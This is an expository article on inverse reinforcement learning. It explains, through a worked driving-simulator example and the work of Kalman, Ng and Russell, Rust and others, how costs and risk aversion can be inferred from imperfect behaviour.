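# Inferring hidden risk aversion and costs from imperfect behaviour

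## The problem of inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are two names for the same task. An observer, either a person or a program, watches an agent such as a driver, pilot, shopper or robot, and looks for the costs and rewards that would make its behaviour sensible. Real agents make mistakes and differ in how much they dislike risk, so the observer often has to infer both the agent's costs and its attitude to risk from behaviour that is less than optimal.

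### A driver who hangs back

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, put ten people in a driving simulator and asked each to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car randomly held its course, sped up, braked or changed lanes. One participant stayed an average of about six car lengths (roughly 25 metres) behind. Another stayed about three car lengths behind a car that made the same sequence of manoeuvres.

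The wide gap has at least four possible explanations. The driver may dislike being close to another car, and would keep the same distance behind one that never braked (a cost). The driver may not mind closeness but fear a rare crash more than its odds warrant (risk aversion). The driver may think the leader brakes more often than it does (a belief). The true chance was 0.3 per manoeuvre, but the experimenters did not tell the participants, who had to estimate it from the driving. Finally, the driver may handle the car unevenly, dropping back through inattention and taking a while to catch up (noise).

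The recorded positions and pedal movements are the same in all four cases. Singh and colleagues describe this driver as highly risk-averse and as overweighting the chance that the leader brakes, so two of the explanations are closely related even in their own account. The difference matters when conditions change. Behind a steady car, a driver who fears a crash will follow more closely, while one who dislikes closeness will not. Telling the driver the true odds of braking should correct a mistaken belief, but a fear of crashes may well remain.

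### A model of sequential choice

To make these explanations precise, the observer needs a model of how an agent chooses when today's action affects tomorrow's options. The usual model is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the present state and action), rewards (a cost is a negative reward), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

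A simplified version of the driver's problem, with invented numbers, has two states, cruising and emergency. While cruising, the driver chooses at each step to stay near the leader or far from it. Staying far has a cost of 1, because the task is to follow closely. Staying near has no cost in itself, but with probability 0.3 the leader brakes and the next state is an emergency. An emergency has a cost of 4, after which cruising resumes. Let γ be 0.9.

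A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. "Always stay far" is a policy, and so is "stay near nine times in ten". The value of a policy in a state, V, is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on. Always staying far is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 and so on, which adds up to −10. For always staying near, the two states depend on each other:

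V(cruising) = 0.9 × [0.7 × V(cruising) + 0.3 × V(emergency)]

V(emergency) = −4 + 0.9 × V(cruising)

The solution is about −8.5 for cruising and −11.7 for an emergency, so staying near is the better policy for a driver with these costs.

The action value, Q, is the total reward expected from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards. For the driver who normally stays near, dropping back for a single step has an action value of −1 + 0.9 × (−8.50), or −8.65, compared with −8.50 for staying near. One lapse lowers this driver's expected total reward by only 0.15.

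The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties these quantities together. Under the best possible policy, the value of every state satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

where r is the reward, p the transition probability, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The expression in square brackets is Q(s, a). In words, a state is worth what its best action brings now plus the discounted worth of wherever that action leads. The policy of staying near passes this test, since −8.50 beats −8.65.

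Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey covering economics and machine learning, explain why the equation has exactly one solution. Applying the right-hand side to any two guesses at V shrinks the distance between them by at least the factor γ, so repeating the step from any starting guess leads to the same answer. They also point out that, apart from ties, the optimal policy picks one action in each state with certainty. The model in this form therefore cannot account for real people doing different things in the same recorded state. Most methods repair this with a softmax policy, which makes better actions more probable but rules none out.

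### The forward problem and the inverse problem

The forward problem is to find the optimal policy given the rewards, the transition probabilities and γ. The inverse problem is to find the rewards under which observed behaviour makes sense, given a policy or demonstrations (recorded sequences of states and actions). Many methods for the inverse problem solve the forward problem repeatedly. They propose a reward, solve for the behaviour it implies, compare that behaviour with the demonstrations or policy, and adjust the reward.

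Suppose the observer knows everything about the two-state driver except a possible cost of closeness, which the driver would incur at every cruising step spent near. The driver always stays far, which is optimal whenever closeness costs more than about 0.19 per step. The observer can therefore infer only a lower bound on the cost, since the recording fits 0.2 and 200 equally well.

That calculation also assumed that the driver is risk-neutral. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure cost of 1 and a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of a cost of 10. Both options cost 1 on average, so a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between them. A risk-averse agent takes the sure cost, and might even accept a sure cost of 1.5 to avoid the gamble. Risk aversion is this preference for a sure outcome over a gamble with the same average, which is different from finding the bad outcome very bad. If the bad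 outcome costs an agent 20 instead of 10, the gamble costs 2 on average, and the agent may turn it down even if it is risk-neutral. When the gamble is over money, the observer can at least see the stakes. A near miss on the road has no price, so the observer has to infer both how bad the driver finds it and the driver's attitude to risk from the same choices.

Two common ways to formalise risk aversion are a utility function that makes large losses count more than in proportion to their size, and a risk measure that can give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. The table applies the second to the two-state driver and compares it with the other explanations.

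| Explanation | Cost of being near, per step | Weight on an emergency | Value of always near | Value of always far | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | 0 | 0.3 | −8.5 | −10 | stays near |
| Cost | 0.5 | 0.3 | −12.4 | −10 | stays far |
| Belief | 0 | 0.5, which the driver takes for the true chance | −12.4 | −10 | stays far |
| Risk aversion | 0 | 0.5, though the driver knows the chance is 0.3 | −12.4 | −10 | stays far |
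| Noise | 0 | 0.3 | −8.5 | −10 | drops back by mistake |

The rows for belief and risk aversion contain the same arithmetic, so no recording of these choices, however long, could distinguish the two explanations. Noise is easier to rule out. An agent who favours better actions picks the worse of two less than half the time, so if each step is independent, the chance of ten far choices in a row is below one in a thousand. On a real road the steps are not independent, because a gap opened by one lapse takes several seconds to close. Noise can therefore explain a longer stretch of hanging back than this calculation suggests, but it is unlikely to explain a whole drive.

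### How behaviour falls short of optimal

Behaviour is suboptimal when another policy would have done better by the agent's own reward. Risk aversion is not suboptimal in this sense. A risk-averse driver may be doing what is best by their own standards, and looks mistaken only to an observer who assumes risk neutrality. Four other things make behaviour suboptimal, or make it seem so.

Slips are the simplest kind of imperfect behaviour. The agent means to do one thing and does another, or chooses carelessly between options that are almost equally good, like the lapse that left the two-state driver 0.15 worse off.

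An agent with limited planning can think only so far ahead. In the simulator study, Singh and colleagues modelled each participant as looking only two manoeuvres ahead, or about three seconds. Chess gives the clearest evidence that people are limited in this way, because we know that a win is good and a loss is bad. Rawat and Rust note that the program AlphaZero beats every human player, so humans are evidently not perfect optimisers.

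Behaviour that looks like a shortfall may serve a motive the observer can't see. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, describe a study that calculated how much better human operators could have done at tracking tasks. The operators came near the smallest possible error, except in the aileron control (the sideways roll) of a simulated F-80 jet, where the subject had held the ailerons loosely and concentrated on pitch. An observer who scored only roll would have judged the pilot poor, but a better guess was that the pilot had other priorities. Economists model such motives as a part of the reward that the agent knows and the observer does not.

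The last source is wrong beliefs, where the agent pursues the right goal but is mistaken about the world. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players whose choice of where to serve was suboptimal. Since a server wants to win the game, the researchers could treat the reward as known and infer the beliefs. They attributed the poor choices to distorted beliefs about how serve direction affects the chance of winning.

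In tennis, the diagnosis relied mostly on knowing the goal. Diagnosis is much harder when the goal is also unknown, and Rawat and Rust find relatively little research on distinguishing an inability to optimise from an irrational belief. In machine learning, too, the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) still lists suboptimal demonstrators as a central concern.

### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

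An observer who only wants to reproduce what the agent does does not need to solve the inverse problem. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, fits a policy directly to the demonstrations, treating them as correct answers. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with IRL, which looks for a reward whose near-optimal policy imitates the demonstrator. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of an expert who demonstrates routes through a city. A cloned policy amounts to a list of which way to turn at each junction. A recovered reward would show how much weight the expert gives to speed, distance and quiet streets, and a planner could use it to find a new route when a bridge closes.

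Cloning's one real advantage over IRL is that it doesn't need to assume the demonstrator acts sensibly. Three uses of IRL can justify that assumption.

The first is prediction under conditions that nobody has yet seen. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data could not show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how a team of economists, including Rust, inferred Danish buyers' preferences from their choices under the high tax and then simulated other tax rates. According to the model, a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. Such simulations are only as good as the inferred preferences, but in field experiments, models fitted to the control group alone have accurately predicted how the treated group would change its behaviour.

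The same property helps a machine that has to act in a new setting. In an experiment that Rawat and Rust cite, researchers trained a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. An ant trained only to match the demonstrations failed completely, but another learned to crawl using a reward recovered by a different method. Google inferred a reward with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips in Google Maps, and improved its measure of route quality by 16–24%. But these benefits are not guaranteed. If the observer has confused what a driver wants with how city traffic behaves, a self-driving car built on the result may do well in the city and fail in the countryside.

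The third use is to judge outcomes by the agent's own standards, for instance to ask whether a new policy leaves people better off. Ramachandran and Amir treat knowledge of the reward as a goal in itself here. This use is the most demanding because it requires the correct reward. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's unknown reward, without recovering that reward. The wrong reward may therefore be good enough for making a car drive like its owner, provided it leads to the right driving, but not for finding out whether the owner would gain from a longer and calmer commute.

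### Where the problem arose

Control engineers were the first to study the problem of inferring goals from behaviour. Optimal control theory could produce the best controller for any stated measure of performance, but engineers had trouble stating one. Obermayer and Muckler report that some designers tried one measure after another until the resulting controller looked good, so the real criterion was the designer's judgement. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, asked the reverse question of which criteria lead to a given optimal policy, and found methods for some simple cases. A year later, Rudolf Kalman gave conditions for linear systems with quadratic costs.

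Such restrictions were needed because, as Obermayer and Muckler observe, if the cost function can be chosen freely, every control system is optimal for some cost function, even an unstable system. They then applied Kalman's approach to mathematical models of human operators, assuming that operators try to optimise. The results were inconclusive, although some trends fitted the assumption.

The founding example in economics is Rust's (1987) *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, which modelled how Harold Zurcher, the head of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace each engine. He had to weigh the waste of replacing a working engine too early against the drawbacks of running a worn one. Rust used the timing of these decisions to estimate the costs that Zurcher appeared to be trading off.

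Machine learning researchers took up the problem around 2000, for much the same reason as the engineers. They could train programs to maximise a reward but often could not write down the reward they wanted. Driving was a standard example because it has many competing aims. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave two uses for an inferred reward: teaching a machine a skill by demonstration, and finding out what a natural system such as an animal is optimising. Like Kalman, they began with the simplest case, in which the observed behaviour is exactly optimal.

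## Recovering a cost from exactly optimal behaviour

If an agent never makes mistakes, every action it takes is at least as good, by its own costs, as every alternative. The observer can turn each comparison into a constraint and look for costs that satisfy all of them. Most methods for imperfect agents loosen these constraints.

### Kalman's question

Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked which cost functions make a given control law optimal. He answered the question fully, but only for linear systems with one control whose dynamics don't change over time, where the control law is linear in the state and the cost is quadratic.

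The simplest example has a single state x, such as a car's distance from the centre of its lane. At each step the driver makes a correction u, which moves the car to x + u. The step costs qx² + ru², where q is the weight on being off-centre and r is the weight on steering effort. The observer sees that the driver always corrects half the error, so u = −0.5x, and wants to find q and r.

With no discounting, the lowest possible total cost from position x onwards has the form Px² for some number P. The Bellman equation is then

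Px² = min over u of [ qx² + ru² + P(x + u)² ]

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to u is zero, so ru + P(x + u) = 0. Substituting u = −0.5x gives P = r. Substituting both into the Bellman equation gives r = q + 0.25r + 0.25r, so q/r = 0.5.

The observer learns only this ratio. A driver with q = 1 and r = 2 steers exactly like one with q = 50 and r = 100, because multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged.

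For a general rule u = −Kx, the same steps give q/r = K²/(1 − K). This ratio is negative for some rules that look sensible. A driver with K = 1.5 overshoots the centre by half the current error at each step, and so approaches it as fast as a driver with K = 0.5. But the formula gives a ratio of −4.5, so this rule is optimal only for a driver who enjoys the effort of steering.

The test can fail only because Kalman restricted the form of the cost. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that every linear rule of this kind is optimal for some quadratic cost if the cost may also include a product of state and control. For the overshooting driver, one such cost is (u + 1.5x)², which is zero when the driver follows the rule and positive otherwise. This cost only restates the rule as a goal, so it doesn't explain why the driver steers that way.

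Kalman's restriction can also help when data are scarce. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) describes a method that fits a linear policy to demonstrations while requiring it to be optimal for some quadratic cost. According to *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies* (2021), this requirement can greatly reduce the number of demonstrations needed if the expert is optimal in this sense, but can bias the result if not. For example, an observer who imposes it could never conclude that a driver overshoots, however clearly the recordings show it.

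### Ng and Russell's inequalities

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell described every reward that makes a given policy optimal in a finite Markov decision process. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and label the actions so that the agent takes action 1 in every state. The policy is optimal exactly when

[P₁(s) − Pₐ(s)] (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every state s and every other action a

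Here R is the list of unknown rewards, one for each state. P₁(s) and Pₐ(s) are the probabilities of each next state after taking action 1 or action a in state s, so their difference is the immediate effect of choosing action 1 instead of action a. P₁ is the table of these probabilities for action 1 in all states, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse matrix equals I + γP₁ + γ²P₁² + …, which counts the discounted future visits to each state if the agent keeps taking action 1. The left-hand side is the change in these visits to each state, multiplied by the reward there. The current state's reward drops out because it is the same for every action.

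The two-state driver from the previous section gives a small example, if we suppose that only the state matters and that hanging back costs nothing. A driver who always stays far can expect 10 discounted future visits to cruising and none to an emergency. Staying near for one step would change these numbers to 9.7 and 0.3. The inequality becomes

0.3 × [R(cruising) − R(emergency)] ≥ 0

All the observer learns is that the driver likes emergencies no better than cruising.

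A reward of zero in every state also satisfies the inequalities, whatever the agent does, because it makes all policies equally good. So does any other constant reward. To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that separate the observed policy from its alternatives as much as possible. Their program maximises

Σ over s of [ the smallest margin of action 1 over any other action in s ] − λ × Σ over s of |R(s)|

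subject to the inequalities and an upper limit on the size of each reward. The margin is the left-hand side of the inequality. The program needs the limit because doubling every reward would double every margin. The λ term favours simple rewards that are zero in most states. Since everything is linear, standard software can solve the problem quickly.

For the driver who stays far, the program gives cruising the highest reward allowed and an emergency the lowest if λ is below 0.3, and gives both a reward of zero if λ is above 0.3. The observer chose λ and the limit on rewards, so the size of the rewards reflects those choices and doesn't measure how much the driver dislikes emergencies.

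*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) proposes a different rule, which finds the smallest reward that gives the observed action a margin of at least 1 in every state. This directly rules out the zero reward. The paper also analyses the case where the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. If some reward makes the observed policy strictly better than its alternatives, a finite sample is enough, and the number of observations needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states. If the policy can at best tie with an alternative, a tiny estimation error may leave no useful reward that fits, and no finite sample is guaranteed to be enough. Some policies are optimal only for a trivial reward.

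### Matching features

Ng and Russell also proposed an algorithm for an observer who has only recorded trajectories. In the lecture *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) calls it an important first step but not very practical. Abbeel and Ng found a better method, which aims only to match the expert's performance.

They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. A policy's feature expectations, μ, are the expected discounted totals of each feature under that policy. The policy's value is then w · μ, where w is the list of unknown weights. If a learner's μ is within ε of the expert's, their values differ by at most ε for every w of length 1 or less, including the expert's own.

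The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and repeats two steps. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights. It stops when the margin falls below ε. At that point, some random mixture of the policies it has found comes within ε of the expert's feature expectations. The number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. One of Abbeel and Ng's test grids had 16,384 cells but only 64 features.

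The two-state driver example shows why the weights may be wrong even when the learner succeeds. Let the features be steps spent far from the leader and steps spent in an emergency. An expert who always stays near has feature expectations of 0 and about 2.1. If the algorithm starts with the policy of always staying far, its feature expectations are 10 and 0. The weights that best separate the two policies are about −0.98 for staying far and +0.21 for an emergency. The algorithm then stops, because the best policy for these weights is to stay near, which matches the expert exactly. But it has inferred that the driver likes emergencies, although each step in an emergency has four times the cost of a step spent far from the leader.

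Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't require the expert to be optimal. A learner that matches a flawed expert performs about as well as that expert.

### Minimising violations of the optimality conditions

Feature matching has to solve the forward problem in every round, which is slow when the problem is large. Another approach uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are equations and inequalities that the solution of a constrained optimisation problem normally has to satisfy. The observer puts the recorded behaviour into these conditions and looks for costs that satisfy them. If no costs satisfy them exactly, the observer chooses the ones that violate them least.

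For the driver steering towards the centre of the lane, the optimal correction u satisfies the condition ru + P(x + u) = 0. Suppose the observer records the driver at x = 1 twice, with corrections of −0.5 and −0.6. The observer fixes r at 1, since otherwise setting every cost to zero would satisfy the condition for any correction. The left-hand sides are then 0.5P − 0.5 and 0.4P − 0.6, and no value of P makes both zero. The sum of their squares is smallest at P ≈ 1.20. The Bellman equation then gives a cost ratio q/r of about 0.65.

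This calculation is easy and doesn't require solving the forward problem, but the result depends on an arbitrary choice. If the observer fixes P, rather than r, at 1, the same two recordings give a ratio of about 0.69. Both choices would give the same ratio with perfect data. With imperfect data, the method needs a way to compare violations of different sizes, which the optimality conditions don't provide.

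### The feasible set as a linear program

Modern work describes all the solutions at once, using occupancy measures. An agent's occupancy measure, d(s, a), is the share of its discounted time that it spends in state s taking action a. Starting from cruising, the driver who always stays near the leader spends about 79% of this time cruising near it, 21% in an emergency and none cruising far from it. Every policy has an occupancy measure, and the observer can recover the policy in each visited state by dividing d(s, a) by the state's total over all actions.

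The total discounted reward is proportional to the sum of d(s, a) × r(s, a), so finding the best policy becomes a linear program: choose d to maximise this sum, subject to constraints that keep visits consistent with the transition probabilities. As Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, explain, the KKT conditions of this program describe the feasible set for an optimal agent. A reward belongs to the set if there is a value v(s) for each state such that

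v(s) − r(s, a) − γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × v(s′) ≥ 0, for every state s and action a

and the left-hand side is zero for every state and action that the agent visits. The left-hand side is called the slack. When v is the optimal value function, it is the loss from taking action a once instead of the best action. An optimal agent can leave actions with positive slack untried but can never take one.

Suppose staying near costs the driver nothing and staying far costs 1 per step. If the driver always stays near, the slack for staying far must be at least zero, so an emergency costs at most about 4.7. The feasible set includes the true cost of 4, along with 2, 0 and negative costs.

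Unlike Ng and Russell's inequalities, this description doesn't require the agent to take a single action in each state. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, extended it to problems such as robot control, where states and actions vary continuously. These problems have infinitely many constraints, and the unknown cost is a function over a continuous space. They approximate the cost and the value function by weighted sums of a limited set of chosen functions, check a random sample of the constraints, and minimise the largest violation, ε. They also require the slack to add up to 1 over all states and actions, which excludes constant costs but doesn't remove the ambiguity known as reward shaping.

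Their result bounds how far the agent's policy can be from optimal under the recovered cost. If the violation is ε, the bound is ε × (2 − γ)/(1 − γ), or 11ε when γ = 0.9. The bound concerns only how well the recovered cost explains the behaviour, so even when ε is small, that cost may be far from the agent's true cost.

An observer who needs a single answer must choose one from the feasible set. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, start with a prior guess at the cost and penalise departures from it (regularisation). Without the penalty, their method reduces to an earlier form of apprenticeship learning. In the driver example, suppose the observer requires an exact fit. An observer who guesses that the cost of an emergency is 3 will keep that guess, because it is already feasible, while one who guesses 10 will lower it to 4.7.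 The true cost is 4, so both are wrong.

### What one mistake does

Suppose the driver stays near the leader for a thousand steps but drops back once through inattention. The lapse lowers the driver's expected total reward by only 0.15. An observer who assumes exact optimality must treat dropping back as one of the best actions, so its slack has to be zero. The inferred cost of an emergency, which had been at most 4.7, is now exactly 4.7, and the true cost of 4 is no longer in the feasible set. The true cost will stay excluded however carefully the driver behaves afterwards, because further observations can only shrink the set.

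A second lapse can make it impossible to recover useful costs. Suppose the same driver later follows a car that brakes with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3, and again drops back once. For this to be optimal, an emergency must cost about 12.1 times as much as a step of staying far, but the first lapse requires a ratio of 4.7. Only zero costs satisfy both ratios, so a driver with two small lapses appears to care about neither emergencies nor staying far.

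Lecturers at TU Darmstadt list the assumption of an optimal expert among the main difficulties of inverse reinforcement learning, because the constraints may have no solution if the expert is suboptimal. Minimising the constraint violations does not solve the problem. After the first lapse, an emergency cost of 4.7 violates no constraints, while the true cost produces a small violation, so the program selects the wrong cost.

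The observer could instead keep only the most common action in each state. That would work for this driver, who visits the same two states repeatedly, but on a real road the exact situation rarely recurs. It also discards evidence, because an agent who favours better actions will make small mistakes more often than large ones. To use that evidence, the observer can limit how far the agent may fall short of optimal behaviour, or model how likely it is to make a mistake of a given size.

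## Stochastic policies as a model of imperfect behaviour

Harold Zurcher, the head of bus maintenance whose decisions Rust studied, replaced some engines after little more than 80,000 miles and others after more than 380,000. If only mileage mattered, the best policy would be to replace every engine when it reached a fixed threshold mileage. Rust points out that no single threshold fits these replacements. Under any threshold, at least one of them has probability zero, so the whole record does too.

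Nearly all real data rule out every deterministic policy in this way. The observer then cannot rank candidate costs, because the data are impossible under all of them. A stochastic policy gives every action some probability, so the data can be more probable under one set of costs than under another.

### The softmax policy

The usual choice is the softmax policy, which economists call the multinomial logit:

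π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ over a′ of exp(βQ(s, a′))

The inverse temperature β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. Only differences in action value matter, because the odds of choosing a over a′ are exp(β × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)]). With β = 0, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the policy approaches the deterministic optimum.

The two-state driver loses 0.15 by dropping back for one step instead of staying near. The table shows how often a softmax agent with two options picks the worse one, for a mistake of this size and for a larger one.

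| β | Mistake that loses 0.15 | Mistake that loses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 27% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.005% |
| 30 | 1.1% | practically never |

β is meaningful only relative to the units of reward, since doubling every cost and halving β leaves the choices unchanged. Many methods therefore set β to 1 and measure the agent's consistency by the size of the inferred rewards.

Softmax also lets an observer reject the zero reward, which satisfied all of Ng and Russell's inequalities. An agent with zero reward everywhere would choose uniformly at random, but the driver stays near in four steps out of five.

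### Payoff shocks that only the agent sees

One reason for making the probabilities exponential in Q comes from economics. Daniel McFadden derived the formula in 1973 for one-off choices, and Rust extended it to sequences. In their account the agent always takes the best action, but part of each action's payoff is hidden from the observer. For example, the driver might drop back to read a road sign. Rust preferred this to adding random errors to an optimal policy, which he considered inconsistent because the observer would assume both that the agent optimises and that it randomly departs from the optimum.

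Suppose each action a has a hidden payoff shock ε(a), and the agent picks the action with the largest total Q(s, a) + ε(a). Let the shocks be independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance that a shock is below x is exp(−exp(−βx)), apart from a shift that makes the average zero. The chance that every total is below x is then the product

Π over a of exp(−exp(−β[x − Q(s, a)])) = exp(−exp(−βx) × Σ over a of exp(βQ(s, a)))

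This is another Gumbel distribution, shifted to the right. Once the shocks average zero, the mean of the best total equals the shift:

V(s) = (1/β) × log Σ over a of exp(βQ(s, a))

A small increase in Q(s, a) benefits the agent only when it picks a, so the derivative of V(s) with respect to Q(s, a) is the probability of choosing a. Computing this derivative gives the softmax formula for the choice probabilities.

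Now suppose that the agent draws new shocks at every step, independent of the old ones. Before it sees tomorrow's shocks, state s′ is worth V(s′) on average, so Q(s, a) is r(s, a) plus the discounted average of V(s′). Putting this into the formula for V gives the soft Bellman equation:

V(s) = (1/β) × log Σ over a of exp(β[ r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ])

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with a smooth function in place of the maximum. It also has exactly one solution, and it approaches the ordinary equation as β grows.

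With β = 10, cruising has a value of −8.34 for the two-state driver, who drops back in 19% of cruising steps. The costs known to the observer account for −8.74. The shocks add the remaining 0.40, because the driver tends to drop back at convenient moments. A driver who always stays near gets only −8.50.

### A bonus for randomness

Machine learning researchers reached the same equations through entropy, which measures how unpredictable a choice is:

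H(π) = −Σ over a of π(a) × log π(a)

Entropy is zero if the agent always does the same thing and highest if all actions are equally likely. Suppose the agent chooses its probabilities to maximise

Σ over a of π(a) × Q(s, a) + (1/β) × H(π)

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must leave the objective unchanged, so Q(s, a) − (1/β) × log π(a) has the same value for every action. Therefore log π(a) equals βQ(s, a) plus a constant, which gives the softmax policy. Substituting this policy back gives the same V(s) as before, and hence the same soft Bellman equation.

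Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives both versions and proves that they produce the same action values, policy and distribution of recorded trajectories. We therefore cannot tell from a log of states and actions, however long, whether an agent has payoff shocks or an entropy bonus.

Entropy was first used in IRL as a rule for the observer to choose between policies. In feature matching, many policies reproduce the demonstrator's average feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the one with the most entropy because it makes the fewest assumptions beyond the data. They measured the entropy of whole trajectories, which includes the randomness of the environment, and this biases the model towards gambles.

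Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by counting only the randomness of each action given the states the agent has seen so far. The multipliers that enforce feature matching are the reward weights, and the policy is the softmax policy with the soft Bellman equation. They also proved that this policy has the smallest worst-case error among all predictions that respect the feature totals, with error measured by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the agent's actions.

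One test of maximum causal entropy used a simulated helicopter with a controller that was optimal for hovering. Randomly sampling the controller's actions produced five flawed flights of 100 steps each. A maximum-margin method in the tradition of Ng and Russell performed poorly, because no cost function made an optimal flight match the features of the flawed ones. The cost function recovered by maximum causal entropy led to a controller that was at least as good as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better. But the flaws in these flights were random, much as the model assumes, so the test doesn't cover mistakes that follow a pattern, as people's may.

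### One formula, several agents

The same softmax formula can describe very different agents. An agent with payoff shocks chooses optimally and looks erratic only because the observer can't see the shocks. An agent with an entropy bonus likes unpredictability for its own sake. Rawat and Rust doubt that people are like this, since it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. Softmax can also describe an agent that makes mistakes, each of which lowers its payoff.

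The differences matter when someone wants to help the driver. Suppose a manufacturer offers two devices, one that always stays near and one that drops back at random in 19% of steps. All three drivers in the table already drop back in 19% of steps.

| Why the driver drops back | Driving unaided | Device that always stays near | Device that drops back at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff shocks | −8.34 | −8.50 | −8.74 |
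| Taste for randomness | −8.34 | −8.50 | −8.34 |
| Mistakes | −8.74 | −8.50 | −8.74 |

The device that always stays near helps only the driver who makes mistakes. The random device harms the driver with payoff shocks, because it has no information about which moments are convenient. An observer with only recordings can predict all three drivers equally well, but can't tell which of them should buy a device.

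Matějka and McKay (2015) instead use entropy to measure the effort of gathering information. Their agent doesn't know exactly how good each option is and can investigate, but does best to stop before all doubt is gone. Rawat and Rust explain that the resulting choices take the softmax form. Such a driver sometimes drops back because judging the gap precisely isn't worth the effort. The inverse temperature β then reflects how easy information is to get, so a dashboard display of the gap should raise it, whereas a driver with payoff shocks would have no reason to change.

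Matějka and McKay's result applies to a single choice. In a sequence of choices, what the agent has learned so far affects what it should investigate next. Rawat and Rust note that the agent's beliefs would therefore have to become part of the state.

### Fitting the model to recordings

To infer a reward, the observer gives it unknown parameters θ, such as the cost of an emergency, and looks for the values that make the recordings most probable. The likelihood of a recorded trajectory is a product over its steps:

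L(θ) = Π over t of π_θ(a_t | s_t) × p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The transition probabilities don't depend on the reward, so the observer can estimate them separately. What remains is the product of the choice probabilities.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, an observer can improve a guess at the weights by following the gradient, which gives the direction of steepest improvement. Ziebart and colleagues showed that this gradient is the observed feature totals minus the totals that the model predicts. Suppose the observer knows that β is 10 and that staying far costs 1, and guesses that an emergency costs 3. The model then predicts a driver who drops back in under 3% of cruising steps and has 2.08 discounted emergencies. The real driver has 1.80 in long recordings. The prediction is too high, so the observer raises the guessed cost of an emergency until the two totals agree, which happens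 at the true value of 4.

With limited data, matching features can give a different result from maximising the likelihood. If the leader happened to brake unusually often during the recordings, feature matching would attribute some of the extra emergencies to the driver's preferences, whereas the likelihood depends only on what the driver did in each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the two methods coincide when transitions are deterministic or the data unlimited. When they differ, feature matching is easier to optimise because it is a convex problem, so gradient steps can't get stuck at a poor solution. Maximum likelihood generally lacks this guarantee.

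Each new guess at θ changes the predicted policy, so the observer has to solve the soft Bellman equation again. In Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm, an outer loop proposes values of θ, and for each one an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation, computes the choice probabilities and returns the likelihood. Rust ran it on an IBM PC, where the inner loop took about a minute for a problem with 90 mileage levels and each likelihood evaluation took about four minutes.

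Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid the inner loop in 1993. Their two-step estimator first measures how often the agent takes each action in each state, then uses these frequencies to work out the values. The softmax formula implies that, for any action a,

V(s) = Q(s, a) − (1/β) × log π(a | s)

Suppose the driver stays far in 19 of 100 cruising steps. Staying far costs 1 and leads back to cruising, so

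V(cruising) = −1 + 0.9 × V(cruising) − 0.1 × log 0.19

which gives −8.34. Applying the formula to staying near, with a frequency of 0.81, leaves the cost of an emergency as the only unknown, and the answer is 4.0.

This calculation requires knowing β and the cost of one action. With β = 5, the same frequencies would give an emergency cost of 3.3, and with β = 20 they would give 4.4. As β grows, the estimate approaches 4.7, the figure that the observer who assumed exact optimality had to infer from a single lapse.

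The two-step estimator is fast, but its frequencies are unreliable in states that the agent rarely visits. In 2002, Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira proposed using the estimated reward to recompute the choice probabilities and then repeating the second step. If the repetitions converge, they give the same answer as the nested fixed point, usually in less time.

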